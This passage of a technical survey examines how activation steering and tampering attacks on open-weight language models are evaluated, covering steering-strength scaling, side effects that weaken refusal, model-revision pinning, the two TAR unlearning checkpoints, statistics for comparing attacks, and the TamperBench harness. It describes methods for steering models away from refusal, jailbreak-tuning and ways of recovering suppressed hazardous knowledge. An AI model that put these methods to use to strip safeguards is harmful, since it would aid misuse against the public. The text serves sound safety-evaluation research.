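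Differences in scaling are easy to overlook. Some researchers rescale *v* to length 1 before multiplying by α, while others use the raw difference, whose length, or norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), depends on the model. *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports maximum norms of about 1,150 for raw directions in a Qwen-3 model and 24 in a Llama-3.2 model. Norms also generally grow with layer depth, according to *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* (2026).

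### The same strength in two models

Suppose two models have activations with only two entries, and researchers add the direction (1, 0) with a strength of 5 to both.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation before steering | (0, 10) | (0, 200) |
| Activation after steering | (5, 10) | (5, 200) |
| Size of the change relative to the activation | 50% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 27° | 1.4° |

The intervention is drastic in model A and barely noticeable in model B. If only model A changed its behaviour, the experiment would not show that B is more robust. To make the changes comparable, researchers can set the strength as a fraction *c* of the activation's norm:

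*h*′ = *h* + *c*‖*h*‖*v̂*.

With *c* = 0.5, the added vector has a length of 5 in model A and 100 in model B.

Using the raw difference can partly correct the mismatch, because models with large activations may also have long difference vectors, but the correction is unreliable. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) compared the two lengths across Qwen3 models in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*. The raw direction was 12% to 27% as long as the activation, with no clear relation to model size, so the same α gave some models more than twice the relative push it gave others. Wu and colleagues also warn that equal relative pushes may have different effects, because models' later layers can differ in how strongly they respond.

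### Three methods on up to 36 models

*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether three published methods work beyond the few models in the original papers. The tests covered up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

Two of the methods try to replace worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Researchers record these outputs while the model reads examples of a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, and later add the sum to the activations for a prompt without examples. A task vector is an activation recorded from a prompt with examples, and it replaces an existing activation instead of being added to it. The third method, DoLa, adjusts the token probabilities and doesn't change the activations.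 It compares the probabilities implied by an early layer with the final ones and favours tokens that have become more probable, which should make answers more factual.

Da Silva and colleagues tested function vectors and task vectors on 11 tasks, comparing each model's accuracy with its accuracy when the prompt contained five examples. The table shows the share of model-task combinations that reached various fractions of the five-example accuracy.

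| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

The search more than doubled the share of combinations that reached 90%. Researchers who tested only the default settings would therefore have blamed the method for many failures that the settings caused. But in 24% of combinations, function vectors still recovered less than half the accuracy after the search. These failures are convincing because the search covered 8 strengths, 8 numbers of heads and every layer, or about 2,000 settings for a 32-layer model. The successes are less certain, since the team apparently chose the best setting and measured its accuracy on the same 50 word pairs.

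The original DoLa paper reported results only for the first Llama family. Da Silva and colleagues found that its scoring omitted a normalisation step, which could favour or penalise longer answers. On one TruthfulQA measure, the paper had reported a rise from 0.41 to 0.64 for Llama 7B, but with correct scoring it rose only to 0.52. Qwen 2 72B fell from 0.63 to 0.46 on the same measure, and only Pythia, of the nine other models, improved clearly on TruthfulQA. DoLa assumes that factual knowledge builds up gradually from layer to layer. In the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, correct and incorrect answers both stayed improbable through the early layers, and their probability then rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing layers gives little useful information.

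The claim that a handful of attention heads is enough for most tasks also did not generalise. On a task of naming capital cities, function vectors for Mistral 7B v0.3 did not work until they included 128 heads, and they kept improving up to 512, half of all the heads in the model. The best layer also varied widely between models and tasks. Post-training tended to make function vectors work better and task vectors work worse, so results for a base model may not apply to its chat version.

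The team looked for an explanation in the models' architectures and found no consistent pattern. None of these tests involved refusal or harmful requests, and two of the three methods differ considerably from adding a contrastive direction. The results are a reason to distrust steering claims based on one or two models, but they do not show how often a steering attack would fail.

### Open-ended answers, probabilities and baselines

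A year earlier, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that the usual tests overstated steering's success. They recommended testing open-ended answers, examining the model's probabilities as well as its text, using measures that allow comparison between behaviours, and comparing every result with the unsteered model.

One example used CAA to make Llama 2 7B Chat more willing to accept changes to its own programming. On a multiple-choice question, the steered model chose the answer that authorised a change to its tone. Given the same question without answer options, it generated a reply that it could not change its tone without proper authorisation. CAA estimates its steering direction from answer letters, so a multiple-choice test matches the format it was built for.

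Text alone can also hide an effect and make steering look like a failure. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards short-term thinking and asked it to choose between a new car now and a better one in a year. It chose to wait, but at the point in the text that determined the choice, the words "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Another sampling seed could easily have produced the opposite answer.

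One proposed evaluation measures how steering changes the probability of prewritten replies that either match or oppose the target behaviour. Steering towards short-term thinking made the opposing replies less likely, but it also made the matching ones slightly less likely. This would have looked like a success in a test that only compared the two groups. Steering for truthfulness with another method, Inference-Time Intervention, made the matching replies more likely and the opposing ones less likely, as intended.

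Pres and colleagues tested one model with 50 prompts per behaviour. For CAA, they used a single layer and strength, with vectors from earlier work, so a different setting might have given stronger effects. GPT-4 wrote the replies, and Llama might rarely write similar ones.

### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a steering benchmark with 500 concepts, open-ended instructions, and common baselines that include prompting and fine-tuning. A language-model judge gives each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so a reply that scores zero on any of them scores zero overall.

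For each concept, the team tried 14 strengths, chose the one that worked best on five instructions, and scored it on another five. They also scaled the strengths to the largest activation they observed along each direction, which avoids the problem of raw units.

Prompting scored highest, averaging 0.89. Fine-tuning methods scored between 0.62 and 0.74, and a trained steering method called ReFT-r1 scored 0.54. Steering with the ordinary difference in means scored only 0.24, even though the team tried 14 strengths for it and prompting had no strength to tune. A direction that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. Linear probes, which are classifiers trained on activations, ranked texts with the concept above texts without it about 94% of the time, but steering with the same directions scored 0.10.

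The benchmark tested only two models, at two layers each, but the scores for difference in means already show how much the layer matters:

| Model | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.297 (layer 10) | 0.178 (layer 20) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.322 (layer 20) | 0.158 (layer 31) |

The two models are almost equally easy to steer when each is steered at its better layer. Comparing them at layer 20 would suggest that the larger one is much easier to steer, while comparing the later layers would suggest that it is slightly harder.

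### Side effects in SteeringSafety

AxBench measures whether a steered reply is still fluent and relevant, but not whether steering changes other behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SteeringSafety* (first called SteeringControl), using 17 datasets that cover harmfulness, bias, hallucination, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty and moral or political judgement. They rebuilt five steering methods from shared components and applied them to Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. For every method and model, they searched layers between 25% and 80% of the model's depth.

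Entanglement measures the side effects of steering. It is the square root of the mean squared change in score across all the datasets that the steering was not meant to affect. If three such scores change by +6, −6 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 4.9. The measure therefore counts unintended improvements as side effects too.

The success of steering depended on the combination of method, model and target. Two methods improved accuracy on one type of hallucination by 50% in Llama, but none had much effect on it in Gemma or Qwen. When Siu and colleagues divided each method's improvement in hallucination by its side effects, a different method ranked first in each model. In Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse. The ranking varied less among three sizes of Qwen.

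The side effects were largest for social behaviour and for moral and political judgement, while reasoning changed by less than 2%. Steering to reduce hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right. When the team steered models to answer harmful requests, Llama also became much more biased and did worse on moral questions, but Qwen hardly changed on either. A side effect in one model is therefore weak evidence that another model will have it.

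Part of the damage came from how the team chose the steering settings. By default, they excluded settings that greatly changed the model's token probabilities on harmless prompts. Without this check, steering worked at least as well for harmfulness and hallucination, but side effects often more than doubled. The paper states that the check excludes settings with changes below the 0.1 cut-off, which is the reverse of its stated purpose. This is probably a writing error, but anyone who followed the text literally would keep the most disruptive settings.

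Even with shared code, the five methods are also not fully comparable, because they differ in where they intervene as well as in how they find a direction. For example, one removes its direction at all layers and tokens, while CAA adds its direction at a single layer after the instruction. A difference in results between these two could come from how the direction was found, whether it was added or removed, or where the method intervened.

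### Method, examples or settings

Steering may fail because the examples were poor, because the layer or strength was wrong, or because a single direction cannot represent the behaviour. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied the effect of the examples using CAA on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 36 datasets of behaviours and personality traits.

CAA takes a difference vector from each pair of examples and averages them. Two pairs with differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2) average to (1, 0). So do two pairs with differences of (1, 3) and (1, −3), but these differences point well away from the average. The cosine similarity between each difference and the average, which is 1 when they point the same way, is 0.98 in the first case and 0.32 in the second. Braun found that steering was more reliable when this similarity was high and when the two kinds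 of example were well separated along the average direction.

Braun also tried seven prompt formats for the examples. The resulting directions differed noticeably but worked about equally well, and mostly on the same datasets. This suggests that rewording the examples would not fix most failures. He concludes that a single linear direction often approximates the behaviour badly. The evidence comes from one model and binary-choice data, so this may not hold for other models or open-ended answers.

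Unintended effects on refusal may be harder to blame on a bad choice of examples. In *Steering Externalities* (2026), steering meant to make models more helpful with ordinary requests also made them refuse fewer harmful ones. The refusal rate fell from 90% to 83% in Llama-2-7B-Chat, from 90% to 68% in Gemma-7B and from 86% to 30% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues studied why steering changes the success rate of jailbreaks in six models, using CAA directions for traits with no obvious connection to refusal. When they combined steering with simple jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50, depending on the trait. The overlap between the steering direction and the model's refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in this effect between traits in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

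Removing this overlap from the steering direction should have eliminated the effect if the overlap were the whole cause, but it reduced the average change in attack success by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. The team suggests that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed part. They also report that larger models are more sensitive to the overlap. But they used the same multipliers for every model and describe no adjustment for activation norms, so relatively stronger steering in the larger models could explain some of that trend.

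In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé provide the strongest evidence that side effects occur with more than one steering method. They used five methods on four models to reduce refusal of harmless requests, and designed the steering to preserve refusal of harmful ones. On plain harmful requests, safety changed by between −10 and +5 points. When they added jailbreak prompts, safety fell by 5 to 30 points in all 20 combinations of method and model. Only two of the 12 earlier studies and benchmarks they reviewed had checked behaviours closely related to the target, and none had checked whether those behaviours survived adversarial prompts.

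Poor settings seem to explain many failures to produce the intended effect, but weaker resistance to jailbreaks appears across methods and models. The settings probably still affect the size of the side effects.

### Fixed settings or tuning for each model

A researcher who compares several models can use one setting for all of them or search for the best setting for each. A fixed setting takes little compute, is easy to reproduce, and leaves little room to favour a preferred result. It can still be unfair, because people usually choose it after trying it on one model.

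Wu, Zhao and Chen tested both designs on five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. With a fixed layer, steering strength in raw units and a simple measure of success, larger models seemed easier to steer. They then scaled steering strength to the activation norm and used a stricter test. To pass, a concept's direction had to favour that concept over a control concept, the control direction had to do the reverse, and random directions had to do neither. At a fixed setting two thirds of the way through the network, 50%, 88%, 25%, 50% and 25% of concepts passed, from the smallest model to the largest. With settings chosen using other concepts, the pass rates were 71%, 100%, 79%, 79% and 75%.

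The fixed setting made two of the models look hard to steer, although most concepts passed in all five models after tuning. But the tuned test also used more concepts, so tuning does not explain all of the improvement. The team's claim that poor calibration created the apparent trend with model size is plausible but also uncertain. When they kept raw units and the fixed layer and changed only the measure and the concepts, the estimated slope was still positive, with a 95% interval that barely included zero (−0.02 to 0.62).

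When steering is tuned separately for each model, every model needs an equal search budget, with the same number of settings and the same prompts for choosing among them, because a longer search inflates the best result. Using the same search rule for every model can still produce unequal budgets. For example, trying every second layer between 25% and 80% of the depth gives about 9 candidates in a 32-layer model and 22 in an 80-layer one. A range of strengths set in raw units can also favour one model.

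The search range can also be too narrow for every model. All five Qwen3 models did best at 80% of the depth, the deepest option in the main search, so the true optimum may be deeper. Random directions need the same search as the estimated direction because they can be surprisingly effective, as the seed experiment on latent perturbations showed.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) steers seven models at 75% of their depth and adjusts the strength until each reaches the same average score for the concept in its activations. This makes the interventions more comparable without a search over layers, but that depth may suit some models better than others, and equal activation scores may not produce equal changes in the generated text. Researchers could instead allow every model the same loss of general ability and compare how strongly steering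 can affect the output within that limit.

Tuning per model is the better design for testing claims about tamper resistance, because an attacker can tune too. A fixed setting is the right test of whether a published recipe works unchanged on new models. Researchers can answer both questions with the same runs if they include the fixed setting in the search and report its result next to the tuned one.

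## Comparing attacks across model revisions

Attack settings that suit one model may fail on another, even if the second is only an update of the first. Developers replace the files of open-weight models, and researchers who publish defences sometimes release corrected versions. If an attack's success rate falls from 60% on the old files to 30% on the new ones, the update may have made the model safer, or the attack settings may no longer suit it. To find out, researchers need to know exactly which files each group tested and decide what counts as the same attack on a changed model.

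### What can change under one name

Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, keeps each model in a repository with a history of changes. Software that asks for a model by name alone normally downloads the latest state, so two groups who run the same code a month apart may test different files. The weights are only part of what can differ:

| What changes | How it can alter an attack result |
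|---|---|
| Weights | The model behaves differently, and a direction computed for the old weights may not fit the new ones |
| Tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | The same prompt becomes a different sequence of tokens |
| Chat template | A new system message or control token can make refusal more or less likely |
| Generation defaults | The temperature or length limit changes in any harness that doesn't set its own |
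| Numerical format | Rounding errors change, and strong compression also changes the weights themselves |

A developer can correct a chat template without changing the weights, and the correction can greatly affect an attack's success rate. When Beyer and colleagues removed the system message in their GCG experiments, the success rate fell by 30 points. A harness that records only a hash of the weight files would miss such an update, but a commit hash covers every file in the repository.

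### How often names hide changes

Developers have no common rule for signalling an update. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, studied 52,227 language models and found 148 different naming practices. For 40.87% of the changes to weight files, neither the version in the model's name nor the documentation reflected the change. The models descended from 299 base models, an average of about 175 each, so a label such as "a Llama model" could refer to many different models.

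Version numbers didn't help much either. In ordinary software, developers use a new major version (from 1 to 2) to warn users that the update may break programs that rely on it, and a minor one (from 1.0 to 1.1) to promise that it won't. On Hugging Face, major versions came with 31 changes on average and minor ones with 10, but the kinds of change did not differ significantly. Ajibode and colleagues conclude that developers often choose the numbers arbitrarily. Readers therefore can't assume that version 1.1 of a model will respond to an attack much as version 1.0 did.

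The 41% figure does not estimate how often an update alters an attack result. A weight file can change because somebody saved the same numbers in another format, and the sample includes language models of every kind, most of which safety researchers have probably never attacked. Models with different names can also differ very little. The team found two text classifiers from one developer that had different names but the same base model and nearly identical configurations.

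Programmers often don't pin their code to a specific model version even when they could. A program can request a dated version such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20" or a moving name such as "gpt-4o", which the provider may redirect to a newer model. In *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells*, Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues (2025) ran a detection tool on 200 open-source Python systems that use language models and found unpinned versions in 72 of them (36%). The tool raised 2,472 alerts, about 34 per affected system, probably because developers choose a moving name once and then repeat it throughout a project. In 73 systems, the code left the temperature at its default, which can differ between models and change over time.

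The team checked 23 of the version alerts by hand and found 22 correct. With so small a sample, the tool's true precision could be as low as 78%. They did not estimate how many cases the tool missed, so the real share of affected systems could be higher than 36%. The study sampled software that builds on language models in general and gives no separate rate for evaluation harnesses, whose developers may be more careful.

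### What a commit hash settles

Researchers can avoid most of this ambiguity by pinning the model, which means recording a commit hash and loading that revision. Schwarz (2026) did this in *The Entanglement Wall*, a study of probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's activations to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. An appendix lists the repository and revision for each of the five language models. Two of them appear in the results tables as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but they are community versions modified to weaken their refusals. Schwarz explains this in the text, but a reader who copied a number from a table would attribute it to Meta's or Alibaba's own model. Anyone can find the right files using the repository name and the hash.

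Schwarz also repeated one experiment with a four-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 32B. Hashes identify the four-bit files exactly, but Schwarz could not verify that the copy came from the same revision as the 16-bit model, because a file's hash does not show which file it was converted from. Any difference between the two sets of results could therefore come from the compression, from different original weights or from the different software used to run the two models.

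In this case the results were close. The study measures a probe by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. The AUROC was 0.824 for the 16-bit model and 0.828 for the four-bit copy. When Schwarz inserted spaces between the letters of the requests, it fell to 0.732 and 0.751, respectively. If the figures had diverged, researchers could not have identified the cause. They can avoid this problem by compressing a pinned revision themselves and recording the conversion software and its settings.

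Even when the tested model is pinned, other parts of an experiment can change. Schwarz checked the labels on the test requests with a hosted model, listed as gpt-5.6-sol with no dated version. Qi and colleagues gave dated versions of the OpenAI models they used as judges, but the provider can withdraw them. Schwarz also withholds the most sensitive test requests for safety reasons. Other researchers can recompute the statistics from saved scores, but they can't repeat the whole experiment.

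Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, consider the problem mainly for closed models. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% when OpenAI replaced the March 2023 versions with those of June. Nobody can rerun the GPT-3.5 comparison, because both versions are gone. Open weights make a stable version possible, but the developer may still update the model or take it down. Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note when and where they downloaded a model, to report their software and hardware, and to keep a copy if they have the resources. A hash cannot replace the copy, because it is of little use once the files have disappeared.

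### Two checkpoints called TAR

Tamirisa and colleagues released two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that use TAR to suppress hazardous biology knowledge. They are separate releases rather than revisions of one release, and their names end in "TAR-Bio" and "TAR-Bio-v2", but people easily call both "TAR". Qi and colleagues tested both and got quite different results.

The standard WMDP-Bio test gives the model a plain question and compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. The first checkpoint scored about 25% on this test, no better than guessing. Qi and colleagues then put the same questions inside Llama 3's chat template. The model now mostly replied in free text that did not necessarily begin with a letter, so the letter probabilities were no longer a fair measure. The researchers instead had GPT-4o, and separately human readers, extract the chosen option from each reply, and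 counted replies with no recognisable choice as wrong. Accuracy was above 45% with both methods. The weights were the same in both tests, so the model must have kept much more of the hazardous knowledge than the standard test suggested.

The template may not account for all of the increase. The runs with the template also included a beginning-of-text token, and in a separate test this token alone significantly raised the first checkpoint's score. The experiment shows that the 25% depended on the format of the test, but not which part of the format mattered most.

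The TAR developers released the second checkpoint after Qi and colleagues finished these tests. They had found many biology texts in the retain set, the data meant to preserve the model's ordinary abilities, so one part of the training had probably counteracted another. They removed these texts and retrained the model. On the new checkpoint, the chat template no longer raised the score.

But the second checkpoint was much worse at harmless biology. Qi and colleagues asked it 100 basic questions about the subject and measured the fluency of the replies by their perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which GPT-2 would have to choose at each step, so garbled text usually gets a high value. The table compares the two checkpoints with the original model:

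| Measure | No defence | First checkpoint | Second checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of replies on harmless biology | 3.8 | 5.0 | 16.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Compliance on SORRY-Bench | 22.2% | 58.3% | 32.2% |
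| Compliance on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

Perplexity measures fluency, not accuracy, so it gives only a rough idea of how useful the replies were. The second checkpoint complied with far fewer harmful instructions than the first and did better at reasoning and programming, but its writing about biology was much less fluent. One paper could correctly report that TAR complies with 58% of the instructions in SORRY-Bench, and another that it complies with 32%, if the first paper tested the first checkpoint and the other tested the second. Criticising TAR for both failing under a chat template and garbling basic biology would combine the faults of two different checkpoints.

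The checkpoint may also matter for the seed tests. Qi and colleagues ran those on the second checkpoint and compared the results with accuracies from the TAR preprint, which first appeared two months before that checkpoint. Unless the developers had measured the accuracies again on the second checkpoint, part of the difference could come from the change of checkpoint. Comparing two TAR results therefore requires knowing at least the checkpoint, prompt format and scoring method used for each.

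### Three ways to repeat an attack

Once the weights have changed, "the same attack" is ambiguous. It helps to separate three tests, although the distinction and its labels are new here and not standard terms:

- **Transfer** applies the old intervention unchanged to the new revision, for example the same steering direction at the same layer and strength.
- **A recipe rerun** repeats the procedure that produced the old intervention, with the same data and settings, on the new revision.
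- **A new search** looks for the best attack on the new revision within the same budget as before, and so estimates how vulnerable that revision currently is.

In an invented example, researchers steer revision A of a model away from refusing. They compute a direction at each of 10 layers and try it at 4 strengths. They choose the best of these 40 combinations on one set of prompts, then measure a success rate of 60% on a fresh set. The developer then releases revision B, and the researchers run all three tests on it:

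| Test on revision B | What they keep from revision A | Success rate | Apparent effect of the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Direction, layer and strength | 12% | It nearly stopped the attack |
| Recipe rerun | Layer, strength and examples | 34% | It cut the success rate by almost half |
| New search | Budget of 40 combinations | 61% | It made no difference |

These results are compatible. The developer's extra training may have rotated the direction that controls refusal, so the old direction no longer matches it well. Recomputing the direction helps, but the best layer has also changed, and only the new search finds it. If one paper reported only the 12% result and another only the 61% result, they would seem to disagree about revision B even though both measurements were correct.

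Transfer tests whether a direction or adapter that already circulates online still works after an update. A recipe rerun tests whether a published method carries over without adjustment. A rerun can fail for reasons other than resistance to tampering. Da Silva and colleagues found that post-training changed how well function vectors and task vectors worked, even when the vectors were computed separately for each model. A claim about resistance to tampering therefore needs the new search, as it does when comparing different models.

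Researchers can get all three results at once by adding the old intervention and the old settings to the candidates in the new search. Giving both revisions the same search budget is harder. The 40 combinations that a paper reports for revision A may have followed months of unrecorded trial and error, while revision B gets only those 40. The fairest solution is probably to run a new search on both revisions with the same code and candidates.

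The chat-template test on TAR's second checkpoint was a transfer test, because Qi and colleagues reused a format change that had worked on the first. It showed that the developers had fixed that weakness, but not that the knowledge was gone. Fine-tuning attacks on the same checkpoint raised its accuracy above 60%.

Even a successful update protects less when the weights are public, because the developer can't recall the earlier revision, A. If the updated revision, B, resists every attack and A does not, an attacker will choose A unless B has abilities that A lacks.

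### Moving directions, adapters and probes

Researchers can use simple geometry to estimate roughly how well an old steering direction should work on a new revision. Let *v̂*₁ and *v̂*₂ be the best unit-length directions in the old and new revisions, and let *c* be their cosine similarity. Adding α*v̂*₁ to the new revision's activations moves them by *c*α along *v̂*₂ and by √(1 − *c*²)α at right angles to it. If researchers remove *v̂*₁ instead, a fraction 1 − *c*² of any component along *v̂*₂ remains.

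| Cosine similarity *c* | Adding the old direction: useful push | Adding the old direction: sideways push | Removing the old direction: share that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% of α | 31% of α | 10% |
| 0.8 | 80% of α | 60% of α | 36% |
| 0.5 | 50% of α | 87% of α | 75% |

An attacker can make up for a weaker push by increasing α, but this also increases the sideways push and may make the text incoherent. Removing a direction allows no such adjustment. These figures assume that a single direction controls the behaviour, which is doubtful for refusal. They also assume that the developer made the new revision by training the old one further. If the developer trained the new model from scratch, its activations have no fixed correspondence with the old ones, so the cosine similarity is meaningless.

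A LoRA adapter stores a change Δ*W* that the user adds to the weights. If the developer has updated the weights from *W*₁ to *W*₂, the attacked model has the weights

*W*₂ + Δ*W* = *W*₁ + (*W*₂ − *W*₁) + Δ*W*.

The combined model consists of the original model plus the developer's update and the attack. The attack may work almost as before if the update taught the model another language, for example, but the two changes may partly cancel if the update was more safety training. Because neural networks are not linear, the effects of the weight changes on behaviour do not simply add up, so researchers have to test the combination.

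A probe has a threshold as well as a direction. Schwarz fitted a separate probe for each of the five models, so the study did not test transfer between checkpoints. The thresholds ranged from 8.9 to 66.4 because the scores depend on the scale of each model's activations. A threshold from one model would be useless in most of the others. Two revisions of the same model should differ less than these five do, but an update can still shift the scores.

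Schwarz did transfer the probes between datasets, and the results suggest what might go wrong when a model is updated. Schwarz chose each threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests from a general collection, then applied it unchanged to 70 pairs of requests, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic. The probes still gave the harmful request the higher score in 83% to 93% of the pairs, but they also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless requests. They blocked at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which are also meant to be easy to mistake for harmful ones. If a model update shifted the scores in a similar way, an old probe could still rank requests fairly well but block nearly all of them. Researchers who transfer a probe to a new revision should therefore report how well it ranks requests separately from its decisions at the old threshold.

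### Whether the gap between two attacks has changed

Papers often claim that one attack is better than another, and an update may change that. Let *x*₁ and *y*₁ be the success rates of attacks X and Y on the old revision, and *x*₂ and *y*₂ their success rates on the new one. The change in the gap, or difference of differences, is

(*x*₂ − *y*₂) − (*x*₁ − *y*₁).

The change in the gap between two attacks' success rates from one model revision to another includes the sampling errors of four measurements. With *n* independent prompts for each combination of attack and revision and success rates near 50%, each measurement has a variance of about 0.25/*n*. The four variances add up to 1/*n*, so the standard error of the change is 1/√*n*. With 150 prompts per combination, this is 8.2 percentage points, and the gap must change by about 16 points (1.96 × 8.2) for the change to be statistically significant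 at the 5% level.

| Prompts for each attack on each revision | Change in the gap needed |
|---|---|
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 150 | 16 points |
| 500 | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points |

The gap between two attacks' success rates can be significant on one model revision and not on the next, without good evidence that the update changed it. Suppose that with 150 prompts, attack X succeeds 58% of the time and attack Y 46% on the old revision, and that the rates are 52% and 50% on the new one. The 12-point gap on the old revision is just significant at the 5% level, while the 2-point gap on the new one is far from significant. This is weak evidence that the update removed X's advantage, because the gap changed by only 10 points, and a change at least that large would arise by chance about 22% of the time if the update had no effect on the gap. To have an 80% chance of detecting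 a true change of 10 points, a researcher would need about 785 prompts for each attack on each revision.

Using the same prompts throughout usually makes smaller changes detectable. For each prompt, researchers can score a success as 1 and a failure as 0, subtract Y's score from X's on each revision, and then subtract the old difference from the new one. The standard error is the standard deviation of these values divided by √*n*. If the standard deviation is 0.6, for example, researchers can detect a change of about 10 points with 150 prompts, instead of 16 with different prompts.

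Variation across random seeds has the opposite effect, making changes between revisions harder to detect. If success rates vary across attack runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and researchers run each attack once on each revision with 150 independent prompts, the smallest detectable change is about 42 points. Five runs of each attack on each revision would lower this to about 24. A small study can therefore detect only very large changes for fine-tuning attacks whose success depends strongly on the seed.

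The gap between two attacks can also shrink because both success rates are approaching 100%. If X rises from 90% to 99% and Y from 75% to 97%, the gap falls from 15 points to 2, although both attacks have become more effective. Readers can recognise this only if the paper reports all four success rates, not just the gaps.

### Rerunning the baselines

If a researcher who has already attacked the old revision tests only the new one and takes the old figures from the earlier paper, they cannot separate a change in the model from a change in the measurement. The judge, the template or the harness may have changed in the meantime, and in *SafetyRepro*, three software packages with nominally identical settings gave scores more than 20 points apart. Rerunning the attack on the old revision is a way to check whether the measurement has changed. If the published figure was 60% on 150 prompts and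 the rerun on a similar set gives 45%, chance is an unlikely explanation, and the researcher should look for the cause before testing the new revision.

The undefended model needs the same treatment. Suppose a developer adds a defence to both revisions of a model and runs one fine-tuning recipe against every version:

| Success rate after the attack | Old revision | New revision |
|---|---|---|
| Without the defence | 80% | 30% |
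| With the defence | 20% | 20% |
| Reduction due to the defence | 60 points | 10 points |

The attack is much weaker on the new revision even without the defence, perhaps because its learning rate no longer suits the model. The 20% on the new revision is therefore weak evidence for the defence. If the developer had tested only the defended models, the defence would have seemed as effective as before the update. Retuning the attack on the undefended model could show whether it can reach 80% again, and the developer should then try the retuned attack on the defended model.

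Researchers also need to test both revisions without any attack. Suppose the developer relaxes the safety training, and compliance with harmful requests rises from 5% to 25% without an attack. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time on both revisions then adds 55 percentage points on the old one but only 35 on the new one. It adds less because the new revision is considerably less safe for people who use it unmodified.

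A full comparison of two attacks on two revisions, with and without the defence, has twelve combinations, including four without an attack. Researchers who can't run all of them should probably drop the second attack before the reruns on the old revision. They would lose the comparison between the attacks, but they could still tell whether the update had changed anything.

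## Shared harnesses and what they standardise

Researchers can rerun old attacks and baselines with much less effort when one program already contains them. A shared harness gives every group the same attack code, test prompts, judge and capability test. Several teams have released harnesses for open-weight models, but the harnesses cover different kinds of tampering and leave different choices to the user. Because of these choices, two papers that use the same harness can still report numbers that are not comparable.

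### The TamperBench protocol

TamperBench tests whether a model still refuses harmful requests after someone has tampered with it. Hossain and colleagues ran it on 21 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, from families including Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The set included base models, chat models, and versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with published defences.

Eight of the nine attacks fine-tune the model. Two use harmless text to imitate accidental damage. Three use harmful requests with compliant answers, and one of these uses French text. The other three are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which adds a fixed jailbreak phrase to the harmful training examples. The ninth attack perturbs the input embeddings without changing the weights.

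For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the procedure is as follows:

1. Measure the unmodified model's StrongREJECT score and its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten answer options.
2. Run the attack 40 times with different settings. A search program called Optuna uses the results of earlier trials to choose the settings for later ones.
3. Measure both scores again after every trial.
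4. Discard the trials in which MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by more than 10%.
5. Report the highest StrongREJECT score among the remaining trials.

With eight fine-tuning attacks and 21 models, this makes 6,720 trials. Each model then gets a worst-case score, which is its highest across all attacks, and an average score across the malicious attacks.

### Why the capability limit changes the result

A worst-case score means little without the limit on how far accuracy may drop. Suppose three trials raise a model's StrongREJECT score to 0.65, 0.80 and 0.90, and lower its MMLU-Pro accuracy by 4, 15 and 40 points. The reported score is 0.65 with a limit of 10 points, 0.80 with a limit of 20 points, and 0.90 with no limit.

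Without a limit, the most harmful trial of full fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B lowered the model's accuracy by about 41 points. The accuracy of a Llama model with a defence called ReFAT fell from 40% to zero. Such models comply with harmful requests, but Hossain and colleagues doubt that the models could help anybody do real harm. Even raising the limit from 10% to 20% considerably increased the scores of several Qwen3 models.

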